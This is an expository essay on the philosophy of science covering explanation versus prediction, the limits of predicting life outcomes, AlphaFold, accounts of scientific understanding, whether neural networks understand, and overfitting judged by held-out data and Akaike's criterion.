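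Scriven and Stephen Toulmin also pointed to evolution. Biologists use natural selection to explain how species arose, but nobody has used it to predict a new one. Hempel replied by separating the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and selection. The appearance and extinction of the dinosaurs are part of the story, but the story doesn't explain either event. To explain the extinction, biologists would need to know a great deal about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors, and anyone who had known all that at the time could have predicted it, at least probabilistically. Hempel thought people overestimate how much of the detail the theory explains.

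Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, replies to Scriven more directly by listing things that evolutionary theory predicts. The theory implies which kinds of fossil should turn up in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils will lie beside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and how similar the genes of different species should be. Douglas counts a claim about the past as a prediction if the person making it does not yet know whether it is true. Scriven was right that the theory does not foretell new species, but biologists can still test it by prediction.

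### Predicting without knowing why

Hempel quotes a character in one of Galileo's dialogues who has heard from gunners that a cannon shoots furthest when it points 45 degrees above the horizontal. The gunners could predict this reliably without knowing why. A falling barometer is also a good sign of rain, but it doesn't explain the rain, because low air pressure both lowers the reading and helps to bring the rain.

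Hempel discussed the small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots do not cause it. Hempel suggested that we may hesitate to say the spots explain the fever because we doubt that the rule linking them is a strict law. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer, which also falls when someone carries it up a hill.

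An argument can meet all four conditions without explaining its conclusion, as a flagpole example usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger shows. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow of 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres. The height, the angle and the law that light travels in straight lines imply the length of the shadow and explain it. But someone who measures the shadow can run the calculation backwards and get the height, 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 metres. This argument uses the same law and true premises, so it also meets the four conditions. But the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height, which is 10 metres because somebody made it that high.

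The best-known example of a mistaken theory that predicted well is the astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, from the second century. In his model, the Earth stood still and each planet moved around a small circle, or *epicycle*, whose centre moved around the Earth on a larger circle. His tables usually gave the planets' positions to within a degree or two, and astronomers relied on tables of this kind for well over a thousand years.

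The tables also predicted when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards, as it does about every 26 months. To get this right, Ptolemy had to make Mars go around its epicycle in step with the Sun, so that it always moved backwards when it was opposite the Sun in the sky. He had to do the same for Jupiter and Saturn, and his theory gives no reason for the coincidence. If the planets go around the Sun, the coincidence is expected, because Mars seems to move backwards when the faster Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth is between Mars and the Sun.

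Hempel and Oppenheim could say that Ptolemy explained nothing because his premises were false. But false premises can produce correct predictions, so they would have to give up the symmetry between explanation and prediction. Douglas reports that Israel Scheffler had pointed out by 1957 that an acceptable explanation has to be true, while a prediction does not. The truth condition is also too strict, because Newton's law of gravitation is only approximately true and so wouldn't explain the return of Halley's comet.

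The barometer and flagpole examples suggest that explaining something requires identifying its cause, and many philosophers drew that conclusion. Douglas cites a counterexample from Peter Lipton, who otherwise favoured the causal view. Air force pilots tended to fly worse after praise and better after criticism, which made criticism look effective. But an unusually good or bad flight is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone says to the pilot. This statistical tendency explains the pattern without identifying a cause for each change.

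### What explanations are good for

Gunners knew that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees, but they could not infer from this how other angles compare with each other. Galileo derived the rule from his laws of motion, and the same derivation showed that shots fired the same number of degrees above and below 45 travel equally far. Without air resistance, the range is proportional to the sine of twice the angle, so a cannon at 35 degrees and one at 55 degrees both reach 94 per cent of the maximum range. Galileo noted that perhaps nobody had ever observed this.

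Evangelista Torricelli's explanation of why suction pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet led to two further predictions. He proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the air should support a column of mercury about 34/14, or 2.4, feet high, and Torricelli found that it did. The column should also be shorter at the top of a mountain, where there is less air above, and Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a barometer up the Puy de Dôme.

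Douglas thinks the critics were right to reject the symmetry thesis, but that philosophers then went too far and stopped asking how prediction relates to explanation. Even Hempel, when he reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, dropped a paragraph that traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force". Douglas argues that explanations earn their standing in science by helping people think of further predictions, which then test the explanations. This requirement is looser than Hempel's had been, because an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails because it leads to no testable predictions, or none that survive testing.

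This also lets Douglas explain why people need explanations. The philosopher Wesley Salmon conceded that Laplace's intellect would never have to ask why, because it could already predict everything. People can't, so they need explanations to organise what they know and to see what might follow from it. Hindsight easily produces a feeling of understanding, so that feeling is no substitute for a test.

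Douglas's proposal is a good guide to which explanations deserve trust. It is less useful for deciding whether something is an explanation at all, since Ptolemy's tables produced new, testable predictions every night without explaining the planets' motions. It also makes the value of explanation depend on our limitations, so it leaves open whether a forecaster who was never wrong might still lack some understanding.

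### The Fragile Families Challenge

If explanations should lead to predictions, a field that can't predict may not understand its subject. In 2017, sociologists and computer scientists ran a large competition to test how well life outcomes can be predicted. They used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results.

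Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for families whose outcomes the organisers had held back. In all, 160 teams made valid entries, many using machine learning.

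The score, R², is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the mean squared error was 20 per cent lower than from predicting the average, so the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the teams. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes.

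By then, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using these data. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile the articles with the poor predictions. Perhaps social scientists understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Perhaps prediction is a bad measure of understanding, because researchers can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth. Or perhaps social scientists' understanding is correct but incomplete, because they have no theory of why lives should be hard to predict.

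The comparison with physics favours the last of these. We still say physicists understand radioactive decay, even though they can't predict when a single atom will decay. Their theory implies how unpredictable each atom's decay should be, and they can check that. Sociologists had no such figure for children's grades, so they couldn't tell whether 0.2 was a poor score or close to the best possible.

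### Why lives are hard to predict

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the best model had predicted poorly. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term those grades covered he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. The survey had not recorded that an elderly neighbour looked after her before school, or that her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better school.

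Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* arises when a model fails to find the true average for such people. Adding families to the data reduces only the learning error. Adding variables reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations of answers, far more than the few thousand families a survey covers.

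The family stories are self-evidencing explanations in Hempel's sense, meaning that the outcome being explained is part of the evidence for the explanation. We think the basement mattered because we know that Charles's grades fell there and recovered afterwards, but another child might have spent a term in a basement and done well. It helps that the lead interviewers did not know the children's grades beforehand, though the families presumably did. The interviews therefore show how surprises can arise, but not how much each source of error contributes.

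The six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure was typically little better than an extremely simple one.

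Another possibility is that the data were too limited. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used a survey of 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about 6 million. Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91 per cent did, and the model identified 66 per cent of all those who had one. The competition's score, F1, combines these two percentages.

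| F1 score | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Model using only stated intentions | 0.64 | – |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Part of the survey's advantage comes from the larger share of parents in its sample, but when Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, its score was still slightly higher (0.63). Much of the rest comes from a question about whether and when people intend to have a child. People who plan to have a child can partly make their own forecast come true.

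More advanced methods didn't help. A language model trained on written summaries of people's lives scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winning entry. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* describes one such model, Cruijff, which did beat a simple demographic benchmark.

The Fragile Families Challenge had no estimate of how accurate any model could be, and the ceiling is an attempt to provide one. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determine who has a child. Chance determines how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. No model could do better than the ceiling in that population, and the real entries fell well short of it. So these kinds of chance explain only part of the error. The rest comes from limits in the data and methods or from chance that the simulation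 left out.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, warn against calling any life outcome unpredictable, because the judgement always depends on what researchers can currently measure. Laplace made the same point with his urns. The Dutch ceiling, for example, treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, although a medical test might reveal some of them. Yan and Rahal's disagreement with Lundberg and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since Lundberg's group defines irreducible error relative to a particular set of data. Better measurements at age nine would hardly have revealed that Charles would move to the basement years later.

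Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, had already argued that researchers should compare a model with the best possible prediction as well as with the best existing one. They imagine two worlds. In one, skill determines almost entirely which books or songs succeed, so anyone who could measure skill could predict success almost perfectly. In the other, luck determines it, and even the best possible forecaster could do little better than predict average success for everything. There, poor predictions would not show that anyone had misunderstood success, and nobody should expect a full explanation of why one song became a hit and a similar one did not.

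The poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge seem to count against sociologists' understanding only to the extent that better prediction was possible. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that, with a few exceptions, nobody knows how accurately a complex social system can be predicted. The Challenge therefore can't show how well sociologists understand children's lives. It found that adding thousands of carefully chosen variables to a set of four improved predictions about individuals only slightly.

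Hofman and colleagues distinguish feeling that one understands something from predicting it successfully, and point out that people can do either without the other. They want social scientists to treat prediction and explanation as complements by choosing a question that matters, then testing proposed mechanisms with predictions registered in advance.

### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

Protein folding is a case where very accurate predictions leave the process unexplained. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often in less than a second. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the chain can't find this shape by trying every possible one. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Biologists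 therefore want to know how the chain reaches its final shape, as well as what that shape is.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's final shape. In a competition whose organisers kept newly measured structures secret, it typically placed the backbone of the chain to within about the width of an atom. It had learned from well over 100,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein, because a change at one can require a matching change at the other.

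This evidence concerns the chain's final shape and gives little sign of the order in which its parts come together. AlphaFold refines its prediction in stages, but its training did not require these stages of calculation to match the stages of folding. Like the gunners, its users can predict the result without knowing how it comes about.

A protein's predicted shape can explain, for example, why a drug binds to it and not to another protein, but it helps much less with questions about the folding itself. In prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a normally harmless protein takes on a different shape and makes other copies do the same. An accurate prediction of the protein's normal shape doesn't explain how that happens.

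## What understanding requires beyond knowing the rules

Two people who know the rules of chess may not both see what follows from them. They are watching an endgame in which White has a king, a bishop and one pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king, which has reached the corner where the pawn would become a queen. One spectator counts the pieces and thinks White is winning. The other looks at the colour of the corner, because a bishop moves only diagonally and so stays on squares of one colour. If the corner is the other colour, the bishop can never attack it, White can't drive the king out, and the game will be a draw.

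People who know the equations of fluid flow can differ in the same way. Suppose water flows at 10 centimetres a second past a wire one millimetre thick. The pattern of the flow depends on the speed V, the thickness D and ν, the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. If we measure lengths in units of D and speeds in units of V, these combine into a single number, VD/ν, which is 100 for this wire. In air ν is about 15 times as large, so air moving at 1.5 metres a second past the same wire must flow in the same pattern. Someone who sees this can answer the question about air without solving anything, while someone who can only run the equations has to run them again. (The pattern itself is much harder to see in the equations. Above about 40, whirls break away from alternate sides of the wire, which people discovered by watching fluids.)

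In *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman compared the world to a chess game played by the gods, with physicists as spectators trying to work out the rules. He wrote that even if we knew all the rules, we might not understand why a player makes a particular move, though we can often understand it roughly, as when we see that the champion Alekhine is gathering his pieces around the king to protect it. Yet in the same passage he wrote that if we know the rules, "we consider that we 'understand' the world". Philosophers have mostly required more than this for understanding, but they disagree about what.

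### Four accounts of understanding

A chess endgame tablebase lists the result of nearly every possible position with seven pieces or fewer, assuming best play. Programmers built it by working backwards from every checkmate. Anyone can look up the position with the bishop and learn that it is a draw without learning why.

The philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argue that an oracle does not provide an intelligible theory. They call a theory *intelligible* to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. In de Regt's later wording, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. Physicists had used similar tests before, and Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus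 understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, traces the intelligibility test to Werner Heisenberg.

The account works well for a gas in a sealed box. If we heat the gas, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. If we halve the volume at the same temperature, they hit each part of the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. We can see this without an exact calculation, but we need some training. De Regt and Dieks accept that a theory can be intelligible to some scientists and not to others.

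A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that its conditions for understanding are too easy to meet, because an invented story can be simple to reason with, consistent, and in agreement with everything observed so far. According to the review, de Regt accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole, which few other philosophers would grant.

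James Woodward bases understanding on the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. His account explains what was wrong with Ptolemy's astronomy. If the Earth took a year and a half to go around the Sun, it would overtake Mars less often, and Mars would seem to move backwards about every 7.4 years instead of every 26 months. Ptolemy would have described this change as a slower Sun, and he had no reason to expect a slower Sun to affect Mars, because he had matched their motions without explaining why they matched.

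But someone with a tablebase can also find out what would have happened in a different position. They can move the bishop to a square of the other colour, look up the new position and learn that White now wins. They could use an accurate simulation the same way, and answer every such question, one at a time, without seeing what connects the answers. Someone who only reads out results can't explain the matter in their own words or give the right explanation when the facts are slightly different. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) reports that both abilities are on Alison Hills's list of what understanding requires.

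Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. He thinks a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the outcome. If a ball breaks a window, the explanation should include the ball's weight and speed, but not its colour or the exact position of each of its atoms. So a full simulation of the atoms could predict the broken window and still be a poor explanation.

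One objection is that people can understand something without an explanation. Peter Lipton's example is Galileo's argument that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast. If heavy stones fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would slow it down. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than both. The argument shows that speed can't depend on weight but doesn't identify a cause. Strevens could reply that the argument proves that bodies fall equally fast without showing why. A more serious difficulty is that Strevens says little about what grasping is, so his account doesn't settle whether someone who can recite an explanation has grasped it.

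Kareem Khalifa avoids this difficulty by treating understanding as knowledge of explanations. People understand something better as they learn more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, and as their reasons for believing those explanations become more like those of scientists who have compared the alternatives. Suppose two people in 1650 both think that the weight of the air holds up the mercury in Torricelli's tube. The first is guessing, but the second has considered the rival idea that the vacuum above the mercury pulls it up. The second also knows that the column is shorter on a mountain, which the rival idea gives no reason to expect. Khalifa's account correctly implies that the second person understands the tube better.

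Newman (2013), in *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, argues that knowing an explanation differs psychologically from understanding it. A student might learn from a reliable teacher that air holds up the mercury in a barometer, know the evidence, and still not know what would happen if someone pumped the air out of the room. Khalifa could answer that this student needs to know more about how the height of the column depends on the pressure. That answer seems right for the student but less convincing for chess, where a player may know every principle and still fail to notice which one matters in a given position.

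On all four accounts, the spectator who looked at the colour of the corner understands the position. The accounts differ on less clear cases. An ancient astronomer who could reason easily with Ptolemy's theory meets de Regt's conditions, at least by the standards of the time, but not Strevens's, because the explanation was wrong. Someone who grasps a correct explanation after a lucky guess meets Strevens's conditions, but Khalifa would say this person understands less well than someone who has evidence for the explanation.

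### Reducing to laws and rebuilding from them

Even if Feynman's spectators found all the rules, they might not be able to work out the rest of the world from them. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted the reductionist hypothesis that everything, including our minds and bodies, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied that this implies a "constructionist" hypothesis, that people who know the laws can start from them and rebuild the universe.

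His argument relies on *broken symmetry*, in which two arrangements are equivalent under the laws but the actual object has only one of them. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The pyramid and its upside-down version are equivalent under the laws, and quantum mechanics predicts that the molecule's lowest-energy state is an equal mixture of both. Experiments agree with this prediction and show the nitrogen atom passing back and forth through the triangle tens of billions of times a second.

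A molecule of table sugar has 45 atoms. It also has a mirror image, and the laws treat the two forms almost exactly alike. But the molecule is so large that turning into its mirror image would take longer than anyone could wait, so sugar from plants keeps the form in which the plants made it. A physicist who used the laws to find the state of lowest energy would get a mixture of the two forms, and would not guess that sugar has a definite handedness. Chemists need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, though not to describe the motion of ammonia, and sugar's handedness depends on its history.

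Anderson thought that each step up from particles to molecules, cells and minds similarly requires new concepts and laws, and that finding them takes as much imagination as finding the laws of the level below. He therefore did not consider psychology to be applied biology, or biology to be applied chemistry.

Chemists now calculate the shapes of many molecules from quantum mechanics, but they usually start by fixing the atomic nuclei in an arrangement they have chosen. That choice supplies the broken symmetry, so the calculations usually fall short of the construction that Anderson thought impossible. A computer powerful enough to follow every particle in a cooling liquid wouldn't need such a choice, but its output would be an enormous list of numbers. Someone would still need the idea of a crystal to notice that one had formed.

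The argument is therefore about what people can work out, and it doesn't show that the laws leave any outcome undetermined. Laplace's intellect, which knows the starting state as well as the laws, would foresee every molecule of sugar. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), in which eight scientists describe examples from their own fields, puts the claim this way: we cannot infer "the field of chemistry" from our knowledge of physics. This version is hard to dispute, because a field consists of concepts and questions as well as facts.

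### Whether understanding has to be true

New concepts often come with assumptions known to be false. The usual derivation of the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, although real molecules take up space and must attract each other, since otherwise no gas would turn into a liquid. In ordinary room air, molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space, so the law is accurate to well within 1 per cent.

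The philosopher Catherine Elgin regards assumptions like these as "felicitous falsehoods", not as defects that better science will remove. The imaginary gas shares some features with the real one, such as the way its pressure rises with temperature, and shows them more clearly than a complete description could. Elgin concludes that a person's understanding can include false claims. De Regt reaches a similar conclusion in *Scientific understanding*. He argues that if understanding is the skill of using a theory to predict what a system will do, the theory must be intelligible but need not be true.

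Strevens replies that treating molecules as points, though false, conveys that their size makes no difference to the result. That is very nearly true of thin gases, and people who understand the law have grasped it. *Understanding Realism* defends the related position that an inaccurate model can give people true information about what is possible and what would happen in other circumstances.

This reply is harder to apply when a theory needs its false assumption. Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, notes that falsehoods are often central to a model and have no available replacement. Boiling is a standard example. At a given pressure, pure water boils at a sharply defined temperature. In the usual theory, the change from liquid to vapour can be perfectly sharp only with infinitely many molecules, and a full kettle has about 5 × 10²⁵. But the theory also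 implies that the change becomes sharper as the number of molecules grows, and with this many, no thermometer could distinguish it from a perfectly sharp one. So even here, the false assumption stands in for something true about large numbers of molecules.

Both examples show that false assumptions can help people understand, but they give much less support to the idea that a theory can be wrong about the main thing and still provide understanding. The assumption of point molecules is harmless because we know when it will fail, for example when the gas is compressed until its molecules are close together. Ptolemy's followers did not know where their theory would go wrong.

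### Learning from models that nobody can read

A neural network that forecasts the weather has millions of weights, and its designers can inspect every one and still be unable to explain how it arrives at a forecast. Many philosophers have concluded that such models can make predictions but can't help anyone understand what they predict.

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that understanding is limited far more by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence that the process in a model also occurs in the world, than by opacity. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, explain the argument with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the model, people of two groups live on a grid, and each moves if more than 70 per cent of their neighbours belong to the other group. The grid ends up segregated even though everyone is content to be outnumbered two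 to one. Schelling used a chequerboard and later researchers used computers, but the model explains the same thing either way. Whether it explains real segregation depends on whether real people move because too many of their neighbours belong to the other group.

Sullivan's example of a learned model with low link uncertainty is a network that classifies moles from photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network is probably using relevant information.

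Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that everyone who uses Schelling's model knows its rule about neighbours, because Schelling put it there, whereas nobody wrote the mole network's rule and its users don't know what it is. Even with evidence that appearance matters in general, they don't know which features this network relies on, or why those features go with cancer. Sullivan is right that it doesn't matter whether a model runs on a board or a computer, but with a network, people usually don't know what process it has learned or how the computer carries it out.

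Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger compared an opaque, learned model of global temperature with a simple equation for the energy that the Earth gains and loses. Both reproduce the warming of the past century only when they include human influences. The learned model therefore supports the conclusion that people caused the warming, but only the equation shows how, through the balance of energy. Buijsman and Durán also doubt that anyone could trust the learned model's answer as much without the equation to compare it with.

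Beisbart makes the sceptical case more systematically, starting from conditions that appear in many accounts of understanding. To understand why a thunderstorm happened, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it, and be able to draw conclusions from it. Beisbart adds that the person must have good reason to accept the explanation, a condition few accounts mention. Suppose a forecaster has only a network that predicted the storm. The network's weights might contain an explanation, but scientists typically can't tell whether they do, so the forecaster has no explanation to accept or reason with.

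This conclusion applies only to someone who uses the network's output without investigating further. Beisbart agrees that scientists can use networks in a longer investigation to find out which factors matter, and says that the more optimistic philosophers mostly have this use in mind. For example, a network that detects cancer from an unexpected part of a photograph could lead doctors to study that part, and the understanding would come from what they found.

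Chirimuuta argues that, in one part of neuroscience, researchers have given up understanding to get better predictions. They record the activity of neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement and use it to steer a robotic arm. In an older kind of model, each neuron fires fastest when the arm moves in the neuron's preferred direction, and more slowly as the movement turns away from it. Anyone who knows this can say roughly how the neuron will respond to a new movement. Neural networks predict much more accurately, but the relationship they learn is spread across their weights, and nobody can reason with it in this way. According to Chirimuuta, about twenty years earlier the simple models had been used for both prediction and understanding.

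Chirimuuta takes this trade-off as evidence that understanding need not be true, because if understanding a neuron meant having the truth about it, the more accurate model should provide more understanding. But a model can predict more accurately without giving a truer account of how the neuron works. Ptolemy's epicycles similarly predicted planetary positions without correctly describing how planets move. The older model may also be roughly true about the one feature it describes. The trade-off is therefore compatible with either view of whether understanding requires truth. Chirimuuta claims it only for models of what neurons compute, and it does not hold throughout science. Kepler's ellipses, for example, improved both the prediction and the understanding of planetary motion.

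### Whether the model itself understands

Whether a network itself understands anything is a separate question from what people can understand with its help, and the answer depends on what counts as understanding. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues show this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance.

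On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists of what a system can do. The test can include new questions, so this account need not favour LOOK-UP. If the table has entries for two and three seconds but nothing in between, LOOK-UP can't answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists of what is inside the system. EQUATION then understands more even if the two programs score the same, because it represents how distance depends on time.

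A good score on a broad enough test is part of what it means to understand under an ability-based account, but only indirect evidence about the system's internal workings under a model-based one. Two researchers can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether a system understands, and more testing won't settle the disagreement until they say which account they are using.

Both accounts have weaknesses. Any test covers a finite number of cases, and a system may do well because its designers tuned it to that test. Looking inside the system is no simpler, since researchers haven't agreed on which internal features matter, and the methods for finding them can be unreliable. A system might also contain the right representation without using it, like a student who remembers Newton's law but always misapplies it. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts and allow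 for combining them. They also discuss whether understanding might require conscious experience or knowledge with the right kind of history.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, the model's parts correspond to the target in a stable way, and the system predicts reliably as a result. The model must also be more compact than a list of the data, so a forecaster that only copies its record understands nothing, however accurate its forecasts are. Freeborn argues that many neural networks meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of separate pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles.

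A common type of network computes a function made entirely of flat pieces joined at the edges. Suppose such a network has learned the map x → 4x(1 − x) between 0 and 1 as ten straight segments of equal width. It can match the map to within 0.01 everywhere in that range, using far fewer numbers than a long table of values. But each segment is accurate only over its own tenth of the range, and nothing in the network corresponds to the single curve that they all approximate. At x = 2, the formula gives −8, while the last segment, extended that far, gives −3.6.

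## Telling a good model from a flexible fit

The network with ten straight segments fits the map closely between 0 and 1 but fails outside that range. Matching past data is weak evidence that a model is right, because a flexible enough model can match almost anything.

### Ten points from a straight line

Suppose two quantities obey y = x, and someone who doesn't know this measures y at each whole number x from 1 to 10. With small random errors, the results are 1.4, 1.7, 3.6, 3.9, 4.3, 6.5, 7.2, 7.4, 9.3 and 9.8. The person fits a straight line (degree 1), a cubic (degree 3) and a polynomial with every power up to x⁹ (degree 9) to these results, each time choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the measurements.

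| | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the ten measurements | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Typical error halfway between neighbouring points | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Error at x = 11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 101 |
| Error at x = 12 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1,054 |

(The last three rows compare each curve with the true line, y = x.)

The degree-9 polynomial has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through any ten measurements at different values of x. We therefore learn nothing about these ten from its perfect fit. The polynomial has overfit the data, matching the noise and losing accuracy everywhere else.

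The error at x = 11 is so large because the forecast there is a weighted sum of the ten measurements, with weights as large as 252. An error of 0.1 in the sixth measurement alone moves the forecast by 25. The forecast error of 101 is smaller than usual. Over many repetitions with new random errors, the degree-9 forecast at x = 11 is typically off by about 430 times the size of the measurement errors, compared with 1.9 times for the cubic and 0.7 times for the line.

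A simple model can predict better than a complex one even when the process that produced the data is complex. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) fits polynomials to 100 noisy points from a tenth-degree polynomial. The tenth-degree fit came closest to those points but made the worst predictions, although it had the right form. With 10,000 points it predicted best, but only within the range of the data and slightly beyond it.

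### Held-out data and Akaike's criterion

Holding back some of the data exposes this kind of failure. If the person above had set aside the tenth measurement, which was 9.8, the degree-8 polynomial through the other nine would have forecast −67, while a straight line would have forecast 9.9.

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* advises researchers to split their data at random into training and test sets before doing anything else, since even using all the data to decide which variables matter can make the test unreliable. It also warns that if they try several models and keep the one with the best test score, they should expect it to do slightly worse on new data, because they used the test data to choose it.

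Held-out data are not new, since someone collected them before fitting the model. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate about prediction, explains that this matters less than it seems, because philosophers who give extra credit for prediction now mostly ask whether scientists used the evidence to build the theory, not whether they already had it.

Testing this way leaves fewer data for the fit. In the early 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate accuracy on new data from the fitted data alone. His criterion is

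AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the *likelihood*, the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the observed data. Lower scores are better. If we know that the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores for the ten points are as follows.

| Degree | −2 ln L | 2k | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
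| 1 | 11.8 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 8 | 19.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 20 | 24.5 |

The penalty of 2 for each parameter corrects for fitting noise. Each coefficient lets the curve follow the noise a little, which lowers −2 ln L by 1 on average. If someone repeats the measurements at the same ten values of x, the old noise in the curve is an error that raises −2 ln L for the new data by 1 on average. The curve therefore seems to fit better than it will fit new data, by an average of 2 for each coefficient.

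The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this result explains why scientists should care about simplicity. Their explanation doesn't rely on the older assumption that nature itself is simple, which is hard to justify. They pointed out that scientists choose between families of curves, such as all straight lines or all cubics. The best cubic always fits the data at least as well as the best line, because every line is also a cubic with two coefficients set to zero. But part of its better fit comes from noise, and that part tends to grow with the number of parameters. Correcting for that number gives a fairer estimate of accuracy on new data. On this view simplicity is a means to accuracy, and a complicated family should do better once there are enough data, as the tenth-degree polynomial did with 10,000 points.

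The limits of Akaike's result also apply to this argument. If the size of the measurement errors is unknown and has to be estimated from the same ten points, the perfect fit implies errors of zero, the likelihood becomes infinite and the criterion selects degree 9. The criterion needs many more data points than parameters. It also estimates accuracy on new data from the same source, so a gap of less than nine points between the line and the degree-9 polynomial doesn't show what happens at x = 11.

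### One parameter, or billions

Akaike's criterion charges the same for every parameter, but a single parameter can hold an entire dataset. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula with one adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

Here x is 0 for the first data point, 1 for the second and so on, and τ is a whole number that sets the precision. With the right α, the formula reproduces any list of numbers between 0 and 1. Boué's examples include drawings of animals and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

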